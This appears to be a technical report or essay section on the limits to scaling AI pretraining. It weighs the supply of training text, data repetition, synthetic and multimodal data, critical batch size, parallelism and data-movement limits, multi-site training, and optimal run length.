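Mixture-of-experts models need more text for each active parameter. If such a model has N active parameters but predicts as well as an ordinary model with 3N, because its inactive parameters also store what it has learned, then it needs as much text as the ordinary model. That is 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. Each token still takes only 6N operations, so training reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. A developer who uses the saved compute to train a better model needs √3, or about 1.7, times as much text as the ordinary model.

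Vladimir Nesov estimates from published experiments that this factor is about three when a model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and about six when it has thirty times as many. He starts from 40 tokens per parameter, based on Meta's tests for Llama 3, rather than Chinchilla's 20.

| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 10^27 FLOP | Text for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
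| Every parameter active, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| Every parameter active, Nesov's ratio | 40 | 82 trillion | 258 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 141 trillion | 447 trillion |
| One parameter in 30 active | 240 | 200 trillion | 632 trillion |

Many developers go well beyond these ratios because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Flash version has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,500 per active parameter. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters that trained on 36 trillion tokens, a ratio 3,000 times Chinchilla's.

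### How much text there is

The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI's June 2024 paper *Will we run out of data?*, puts the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using the same text several times. The allowance for reuse raised the estimate two- to fivefold, so 300 trillion corresponds to perhaps 60 to 150 trillion different tokens. Multiplying 300 trillion by four to allow for four passes would therefore count the repetition twice.

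Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of training text between 2026 and 2032. That stock would be enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If developers trained on five times as much text as is compute-optimal, they would use it up by 2027. In 2022 Epoch AI had wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, partly because it assumed that about half of such text had to come from sources like books and scientific papers. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better.

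| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | 48 trillion, including images and audio |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2026 | About 50 trillion |

The Llama 3.1 figure comes from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, the one for Llama 4 from the newsletter Import AI (2025), and the one for MiMo from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Disclosed training sets doubled in size between 2024 and 2025 and have grown more slowly since. This may be weak evidence about the largest runs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose theirs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that The New York Times put the training compute of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run of that size needs only slightly more text than MAI-Base-2 had.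 If the model were a mixture of experts with one parameter in eight active, it would need nearly three times as much.

The available text is also unevenly distributed across languages, and some of it is hard to access. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national training datasets by 2028. *Common Corpus* notes that web text is becoming harder to acquire and use, in part because AI companies trained on so much of it without permission. Private messages would add a lot of text, but Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use them at scale because of the law and because competing companies hold them.

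### Repeating the same text

A developer with spare compute but no more text can still improve its model by making it larger, though only up to a limit. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, 49% of the reducible loss comes from the data term when compute is split optimally between model size and data. A larger model can't reduce that part, so even an infinitely large one would improve only as much as a 56-fold increase in compute would allow with unlimited text. Epoch AI calculated a similar limit of about a hundredfold.

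The alternative is to go over the text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what this is worth, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion training tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Further passes helped less and less until they added nothing. They described this by replacing the token count in the loss formula with a smaller, effective one:

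effective D = U × [1 + K(1 − e^(−(R−1)/K))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes and K is a fitted constant. With K set to 15, close to the fitted value, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. However many passes are made, the equivalent never exceeds 16 times as much fresh text.

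The weakness of this formula is that extra passes can never do harm, whereas in practice they can. A model that sees the same documents too often overfits, which means that it memorises their details and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty. The simplest version of their law is

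L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token, since a larger model can memorise more. P is a fitted constant. The team trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law predicted would be best, which is a better test than fitting a curve to finished runs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the plain Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes through the data, and that model reached a loss of 3.02 nats. The 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a loss of 2.96. A more detailed version of the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, for a loss of 2.88. They traced much of the disagreement with the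 2023 law to its starting constants, which came from Hoffmann's runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the 2023 team's own single-pass runs, and refitted constants explained 99%.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each training run on repeated text with measured runs on fresh text, instead of relying on a fitted law. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The claim that text can be used for four passes with little loss of value was therefore roughly right, but the number of passes depends on the ratio of text to model size.

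The timing of repeated text also matters. Training on the same portion several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats through the run, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. That is about 19 times the improvement Magic got on research papers from a tenfold increase in compute.

### Much larger models on the same text

Chai and Xiong predicted that training on 500 million different tokens would give the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Any further compute made the model worse. If that held for the world's whole stock of text, there would be a hard limit on how much compute pretraining could usefully absorb.

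Other results suggest that the ceiling depends on the training settings. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so the model retains mainly what training repeatedly reinforces. Lovelace and colleagues found that making weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The stronger setting raised the loss when models saw the data only once, but lowered it when the data was repeated. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP of compute, the best option under normal weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two passes. Under strong weight decay, it was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six passes, which had a loss 0.13 nats lower.

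In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) at the research company Q Labs argue that earlier laws predict rising loss only because they keep weight decay fixed. They instead increase it steeply with both model size and the number of passes over the data. They also use ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. These models can be trained separately, but it takes less compute to save several versions of one model during a single run, raising and lowering the learning rate between them so that they differ. Their law adds an ensembling term to the one from Lovelace and colleagues, and predicts that loss on a fixed dataset keeps falling as compute grows.

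*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) gives some theoretical support for ensembles. It shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that part of the error from overfitting varies from one trained model to the next. Averaging across an ensemble cancels much of that part, so training can continue for longer before the loss starts to rise. In the paper's small language-model experiments, an ensemble could also beat a single wider or deeper model with the same budget of parameters and tokens.

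| Study | Scale tested | Best use of extra compute when text is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens | More passes, and a somewhat larger model |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Fitted on up to 1 billion parameters and 6 billion different tokens | A larger model, and eventually fewer passes |
| Chai and Xiong | 361 million parameters in the main tests, 2 billion in others | Both equally, up to five or six passes |
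| Vegesna and colleagues | Fits shown for 50 million different tokens, checked at 16 times the fitted compute | Larger models, more passes and larger ensembles |

At 16 times the fitted compute, the Q Labs settings came within 0.01 nats of the best loss, which is a respectable check. The headline result extrapolates much further, to 10^29 FLOP and 5 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times as much text as in the fits the company shows. At that scale, the law gives about 7,000 times Chinchilla's parameter count, or more than a quadrillion parameters across the whole ensemble. Using an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token unless the developer can distil them into one model.

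Even the form of the law is unsettled. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that model size and data shouldn't be in separate terms when text is scarce, and reports a better fit with a formula that combines them. It tested only up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million unique tokens. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much text as the largest dataset in Lovelace's study. I trust these papers on the direction of each effect, and on the first few passes over the data being worth most of the compute they use, but not on where the limit is for a trillion-parameter model.

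### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov uses these points to forecast the largest pretraining runs. He assumes three months of training at 40% utilisation and a supply of up to 200 trillion unique tokens, of which perhaps half are text. When a run needs more tokens than that, he assumes the developer repeats the data and enlarges the model by the same factor. In 2028, for example, the ideal run would use 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the developer would make 2.1 passes over the data and train a model 2.1 times as large as it would otherwise choose.

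| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Shortfall | Passes | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 160 trillion | None | 1 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 350 trillion | 1.75-fold | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 900 trillion | 4.5-fold | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3,000 trillion | 15-fold | 3.9 | 48 trillion |

The 2026 figure is plausible, given the New York Times estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The later rows depend on data centres that companies have not built yet, and the figure of 200 trillion tokens is an assumption.

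Much of the shortfall comes from the assumed model design. Nesov assumes that from 2028 models will have 30 times as many total parameters as active ones and will train on 240 tokens per active parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, the 2028 run would need 258 trillion tokens, only 1.3 times the supply. A developer short of text could therefore use a less sparse model, but would lose some of the compute savings from sparsity.

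By Nesov's estimates, the shortage of text slows progress but doesn't stop it. The 2028 run has 15 times the compute of the 2026 run, and greater sparsity should make that as useful as 30 times. He guesses that the shortage reduces this to about 20 times. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, 30 times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 45%, and 20 times by 41%.

The guess could be too optimistic, because the studies of repetition tested ordinary models. They don't show whether the overfitting penalty for a mixture of experts depends on its active parameters or on all of them. Chai and Xiong's fitted penalty, in bits per byte, is

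0.0203 × [(R − 1)N/U]^1.07

For the 2028 model, this gives a negligible 0.0007 if N means the 7.9 trillion active parameters. If N means all 240 trillion parameters, it gives 0.027, slightly more than Magic gained on research papers from ten times the compute. Extending the formula this far is speculative. But the two estimates differ about fortyfold, and a test on mixture-of-experts models of moderate size could show which is closer to the truth.

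### Filtering and rewriting text

The amount of text a training run needs also depends on how the text was prepared. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from the same web crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They used these datasets to train more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens.

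Cleaning the text changed the exponents of the loss formula as well as its other constants. The compute-optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.52 on one dataset and 0.70 on another, so ten times the compute would require 3.3 times the text on the first and five times on the second. With the compute used to train Llama 3.1, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182, so the square-root rule is only a rough guide.

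The curves for different datasets often crossed. For example, Microsoft AI's code-heavy mixture overtook its science-heavy one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large cluster has to repeat it more often.

The most striking result came from deleting exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text but, on the fitted curves, cut the compute needed about a hundredfold. That estimate should be treated cautiously, because the largest run within the study's ranges would take about 10^22 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times less than Llama 3.1. The fitted loss floor for the deduplicated text was also only 0.05, which would make web text almost perfectly predictable. Extending a curve with the wrong floor can produce a huge apparent saving.

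### Synthetic text

Developers can also have models write the training text. Meta says it used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 in 2024. By 2026 the practice was common. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a 17-trillion-token dataset for which the developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Web and question-answering text makes up only a quarter of the bytes in the open training data that *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists. Most of the rest is worked reasoning, rewritten documents and generated tasks.

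Rewriting a web page adds few new facts. It can present the existing ones more clearly, or as questions and answers, and the new wording makes the page harder for a model to memorise than repeating the same sentences would. Ardalani and colleagues found that a mixture of synthetic and natural text worked better than either alone, though the best proportion changed with scale.

Synthetic text can add to the supply of training data in mathematics and programming, where software can check a model's answers and discard the wrong ones. In 2024 Epoch AI thought these were the only areas in which synthetic text reliably helped. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to produce training examples in this way.

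Training on synthetic text is riskiest when nothing checks that text. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) describes model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output drift away from the original text, and notes that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language. Rare expressions and facts are lost first because a model seldom produces them. Keeping human-written text in the training data reduces the risk.

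A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. If the model generating the text and the model being trained are the same size, generating synthetic text therefore adds about a third to the compute needed to train on it. A company with a very large cluster can supply that extra compute more easily than it can find another 100 trillion tokens of good human writing.

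### Images and video

Images, audio and video would enlarge the supply considerably. Epoch AI counts one image, or one second of video, as roughly 30 tokens of text, so 100 trillion tokens would take about 930 million hours of video. Developers already use such data, but in very different amounts. MiMo-V2.6-Flash trained on 22 trillion tokens, nearly half its total, in a stage that mixed text, images and audio, while the larger Pro model trained on only 3 trillion in that stage.

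How developers combine text and image data matters. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) compared several schedules with the same total number of text and image tokens, and found that adding a small share of images early worked better than adding a large share late. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), the score on MMBench, a test of image understanding, rose from 30% to 43% as training grew from 25 billion to 275 billion tokens.

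Neither result shows that images can replace missing text. A model may learn from video how objects move and still learn nothing about law or algebra. To find out how well a trillion tokens of video make up for missing text, a developer would have to add them to a training run that is short of text, then compare the loss on text alone with the loss after a second pass over the existing text.

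## How many accelerators one run can use

Even with enough training text, adding chips to a run helps only if they all have useful work to do at the same time. Each training step needs the parameters updated in the previous one, so the steps have to run one after another. A larger cluster therefore has to split each step into smaller pieces, and the chips spend more of their time exchanging results.

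### Ways to split a training step

Developers combine four ways of splitting a training step across chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) compares them by how much data the chips must send.

Data parallelism makes several copies of the model and gives each copy a different part of the batch. Each copy computes a gradient, the list of parameter changes that would improve its predictions. Once per step, the copies average their gradients so that they all begin the next step with the same parameters. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter during this averaging, however many copies there are.

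Tensor parallelism splits the work within a layer across several chips. Most of that work is multiplying large matrices, and each chip multiplies one slice. The chips have to add up their partial results before the next calculation can begin, so they exchange data in every layer, on both the forward and backward passes.

Pipeline parallelism places consecutive layers on different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next. If the whole batch moved through together, only one group would work at a time. Developers therefore split the batch into m portions that follow one another. With P groups, the idle share of the time is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m). For 16 groups, that is 48% with 16 portions and 19% with 64. A newer schedule moves part of the backward calculation into the gaps and can remove all the idle time if there are at least 2P − 1 portions.

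Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it.

The formulas in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper show how unequal the traffic is. For example, a model might have 320 billion parameters in 100 layers, each 20,000 numbers wide, and process 4 million tokens per step. A cluster of 8,192 chips could hold 64 copies of it, each split into 16 groups of layers with 8 chips per group.

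| Method | What the chips send | How often | Numbers sent per step, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 64 copies | Gradients | Once per step | 40 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | Partial results | In every layer, for every portion | 224 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism, 16 groups | Outputs of a group's last layer | Between groups, for every portion | 2.4 trillion |
| Expert parallelism, 8 groups (in a similar mixture of experts) | Tokens' internal values | In nearly every layer, for every portion | 14 trillion |

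The timing of communication between chips matters as much as its volume. Engineers at Meta report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) that chips can usually average gradients while other calculations continue. Tensor parallelism often makes chips wait for data, so developers use it only among those with the fastest links. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs with such links, according to the company's 2026 article on benchmark results, *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. The H100 machines that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied connected eight.

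### Critical batch size

The simplest way to use more chips is to add copies of the model and enlarge the batch so that each copy has enough data to process. This stops working well at the critical batch size. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model, like an opinion poll of a few people. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, so training can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. But once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the computation in each step and gives almost the same direction.

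Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off for reaching a given loss with a batch of B tokens:

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

D_min is the number of tokens the run would need with very small batches, S_min is the number of steps it would need with very large ones, and B_crit is the critical batch size.

| Batch, as a multiple of B_crit | Tokens, as a multiple of D_min | Steps, as a multiple of S_min |
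|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by 82% and raises the computation by 82%. Increasing it further to ten times the critical size cuts the remaining steps by only 45% and takes 5.5 times as much computation as at the critical size.

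### How the critical size grows

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to find out what determines the critical size. They defined it more strictly, as the batch at which a run needs 20% more tokens than it would with an efficient small batch. When they held the amount of text fixed, larger models had almost the same critical size as smaller ones. When they held the model fixed and trained it on more text, the critical size grew. For a 302-million-parameter model it was, in tokens:

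B = 22.91 × D^0.47

Bergsma and colleagues used a different model design, dataset and learning-rate schedule and got an exponent of about 0.46. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the steps needed at each batch size depend mostly on the amount of text. This agreement is good evidence for the general pattern, though all the results come from small models.

An older idea is that the critical size depends on the loss. As a model approaches perfect prediction, its remaining errors become harder to detect, so each step needs a larger sample to find the direction of improvement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from this that the critical size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, and so grows roughly as compute to the power 1/6. Bergsma and colleagues found that loss alone didn't explain their measurements across models of different sizes.

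Whichever rule is right, the batch grows much more slowly than the cluster. Ten times the compute raises the critical batch size about 1.5-fold under the loss rule and 1.7-fold under Zhang's formula, if the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. A rule from DeepSeek gives the largest increase of those Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider, 2.1-fold. If a developer uses ten times as many chips for the same number of days, each chip therefore gets only about a fifth to a seventh as many tokens in each step.

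Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points in a run. They continued training from saved versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't leave the loss noticeably higher. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. The usual shortcut, which uses the noise in the gradient, gave estimates of the critical size that were several orders of magnitude too low. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still describes the shortcut as useful for intuition, but not as an exact estimate.

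The levelling off is a reason not to extend Zhang's formula too far, though the two studies don't clearly conflict. Merrill and colleagues cite a training budget of 600 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a batch size of about 8 million tokens, within a factor of about two of their measurement.

Training methods can also change the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, the optimizer Microsoft AI used for MAI-Base-2, remains effective at much larger batches than AdamW, the usual choice. In its tests, Muon with large batches reached a lower loss than AdamW with smaller ones. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) finds that the classic formula fails under a now common schedule that holds the learning rate steady for most of the run. Past a certain point in such runs, larger batches needed less text to reach a given loss, the opposite of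 what the formula predicts. Both results suggest that developers can now use larger batches than the older measurements imply.

### An example with 100,000 and a million chips

At Chinchilla's ratio, a 90-day run would train on about 32 trillion tokens with 100,000 chips and about 100 trillion with a million. Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of 51 million tokens for the smaller run and 87 million for the larger, or 510 and 87 tokens per chip.

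No single chip can hold a model with trillions of parameters, so a group of chips shares each copy. Each group needs a large enough share of the batch to keep its chips busy. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it stays fully busy only when the matrices it multiplies measure at least about 900 numbers on each side. If each copy splits its share of the batch into 32 portions to keep 16 groups of layers busy, it needs at least 32 × 900, or about 29,000, tokens in every step. Dividing the batch size by 29,000 gives the largest useful number of copies, and dividing the number of chips by that result gives the fewest chips each copy must occupy.

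| Tokens per step | Tokens per chip, 100,000 chips | Tokens per chip, a million chips | Fewest chips per copy, 100,000 chips | Fewest chips per copy, a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's usual assumption) | 40 | 4 | 720 | 7,200 |
| 17 million (Merrill's plateau) | 170 | 17 | 170 | 1,700 |
| 51 or 87 million (Zhang's formula) | 510 | 87 | 56 | 330 |

With 87 million tokens per step, each copy of the model on the million-chip cluster needs at least 330 chips, or about 21 for each of its 16 groups of layers. Those 21 fit in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. With 4 million tokens per step, each group of layers would have 450 chips, so tensor parallelism would have to use the slower links between racks. A million chips can therefore work on one model fairly comfortably if the batch can grow to tens of millions of tokens. The formula that predicts the batch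 can grow that large comes from runs on at most about 25 billion tokens, and the million-chip run would use 4,000 times as many.

The developer could also use a batch larger than Zhang's limit. By the equations above, a batch five times that limit would cut the number of steps by two thirds but require two thirds more text and computation, and that much text may not exist. Bergsma and colleagues suggest training a smaller model on more text, which makes each step faster and also raises the critical batch size. In their tests with large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both time and compute, but needed more text.

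### Limits from moving data

If the batch can't grow enough, each copy of the model has to spread over more chips, which increases the traffic between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find when this traffic starts to waste the chips. It searches all combinations of the four methods for the fastest way to complete a three-month run, assuming no chip ever fails. They set the limit at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

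For H100s, that happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for models that use every parameter for every token, and at 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. A 90-day run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation. A run on a million H100s, at 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, is well below the limit, but Nesov's projected run for 2028 is right at it.

Adding chips beyond the limit still speeds up training, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then typically falls in proportion to the number of chips raised to the power −1/3 or −1/4, so doubling the cluster would raise its total speed by 59–68%.

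Latency, the minimum time a calculation or message takes however small it is, sets a harder limit. Suppose each matrix multiplication and its communication take at least 9 microseconds. If a model with 100 layers must do 400 of these in sequence in each step, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months allow at most about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with about 430 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio. The run would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips could not make it larger without a longer schedule.

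Both limits are very sensitive to the assumptions. In the paper's simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the number of layers. A batch of 87 million tokens instead of 4 million would raise the limit almost 500-fold if the number of layers stayed the same. With DeepSeek's rule for batch size, the full simulator gives 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Their own estimate is best read as cautious for its time, and batch size is a larger source of uncertainty than hardware.

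Hardware could move the limit too:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in machines of eight | 2 × 10^28 |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| Every H100 linked at the speed used within a machine | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 |

These figures are for models that use every parameter for every token. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are a step towards the third row. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach in Meta's MTIA 300 chip, which has networking built into the chip package and separate circuits that handle communication while the main ones keep calculating.

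Faster chips don't raise the limit by themselves, because they finish their calculations sooner and so need data faster. The simulator gives a limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for H100s, slightly lower than the 3 × 10^28 FLOP for the older A100s. H100s do arithmetic roughly three times as fast as A100s, but the links between machines are only twice as fast.

### Networks for more than 100,000 chips

Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. Si and colleagues report that a message between racks in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, while a message between zones takes 15 times as long and one between buildings takes 30 times as long.

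Nvidia's standard communication software made these delays worse. It copied data into a temporary buffer on the sending GPU, sent it in small pieces and copied it again on arrival. The copying occupied circuits that the GPU needed for training, and the pieces were too small to use a long link's full capacity. Meta's replacement, NCCLX, sends data straight from one GPU's working memory to another's. At first this flooded the network with large messages, so the engineers limited how much data each connection could have in transit, with higher limits for longer links.

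For Meta's Llama 4 models, NCCLX shortened training steps by up to 12%, so the same chips could do up to about 14% more work in the same time. It also made a job on 96,000 GPUs start as much as 11 times faster, which saves time whenever a fault forces a restart. Si and colleagues compare NCCLX only with the older software, so their results don't show how much of the chips' peak speed Meta achieved.

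Other public measurements stop at much smaller clusters. The largest entries on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry benchmark from 2026, used 8,192 GPUs. Microsoft trained a version of Llama 3.1 405B to the required quality in 7.07 minutes, and the cloud company CoreWeave did the same for a DeepSeek model in 2.02 minutes. The benchmark ranks entries by time rather than utilisation, and runs this short can't show how a cluster performs over months. The 18% utilisation estimated for MAI-Base-2 with the 6ND rule is more informative, but that run used only 16,000 chips. Nobody outside the leading companies can tell how far utilisation falls between 16,000 and 100,000 chips.

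Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI adds GPUs at Colossus 2 in multiples of 110,000 because only so many optical fibres can plug into the central switch, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in September 2026. This suggests that the site consists of blocks of about 110,000 GPUs, each with its own central switch. A run across several blocks would then depend on the links between them, which Musk's explanation doesn't cover.

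### Training across several sites

A developer can also join sites that are far apart, and Microsoft has planned for this on the largest scale. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates that each standard GPU building in Microsoft's Fairwater programme holds more than 150,000 GB200s. It says Microsoft planned to link its main AI regions at more than 300 terabits per second, with room to expand beyond 10,000.

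A link of that speed should be enough for ordinary synchronous training if each site holds complete copies of the model and the sites exchange only gradients. Suppose two sites train a model with 5 trillion parameters. In each step, each site sends one 16-bit number per parameter to the other, or 80 terabits, which takes about 0.3 seconds. A distance of 1,000 kilometres adds only about 5 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel that far through fibre. The million-chip run in the example above would take 1.15 million steps in 90 days, or 6.8 seconds per step, which would leave enough time for the exchange.

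A mixture-of-experts model is harder to train across sites, because they must exchange gradients for all its parameters, not just the active ones. With 40 trillion parameters in total and 5 trillion active, the exchange would take about 2 seconds, though the chips could do much of it while calculating. Tensor parallelism between the sites would be far too slow, since it requires an exchange in every layer. These estimates assume planned capacity, and Microsoft hasn't published results from a run that uses it.

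DiLoCo, a method developed at Google, reduces the traffic by letting groups of chips synchronise rarely. Each group trains its own copy of the model on different text for a set number of steps, H. The system then averages the changes in the groups' parameters and uses that average as if it were a gradient to update the shared model. It also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, and this works much better than just averaging the models. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times, so the groups never send the whole model at once.

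The groups in those versions still had to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, removes this wait, so a fault in one group no longer stops the others. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the updated parameters while training continues.

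The Google team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight groups. It reports test scores rather than a difference in loss:

| Model and method | Average on text tests | Average on image tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, ordinary training | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active parameters, ordinary training | 68.4 | 54.9 |
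| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo | 67.9 | 55.1 |

On the 5-billion-parameter model, the method needed about 100 times less bandwidth. With the same reduction, the two sites with the 40-trillion-parameter model would need a link of about 1 terabit per second. The penalty of 0.3 to 0.5 points on text could be noise, and the scores also matched for a 9-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. But test scores may not show a small difference in loss, and such a difference matters at the largest scales.

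The tests were also tiny compared with a 90-day run on a million chips. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than such a run. The paper's results for up to 2.4 million chips come from simulated failures, while the real hardware numbered in the thousands of chips. The team reports that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but the evidence covers only models up to 9 billion parameters.

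DiLoCo may be most useful for combining chips that don't match. One test used two types of Google TPU, and the slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest. When all the groups had to wait for each other, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When they didn't have to wait, they did useful work all the time, and the text score was slightly higher. SpaceX ran into this kind of mismatch at Colossus 1.

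### How long a run should last

A developer who can't use more chips at once could train for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020. Longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

The reason is that a run which starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, which together make a 4.05-fold gain. Suppose that a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. A run of t years has to start t years earlier, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of 4.05^t. What it achieves is therefore proportional to

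t × 4.05^(−t)

This is greatest when t is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). A 12-month run achieves only 6% less than one of the best length, and a three-month run achieves 33% less. An 18-month run achieves about as much as a three-month run but uses six times the chip time.

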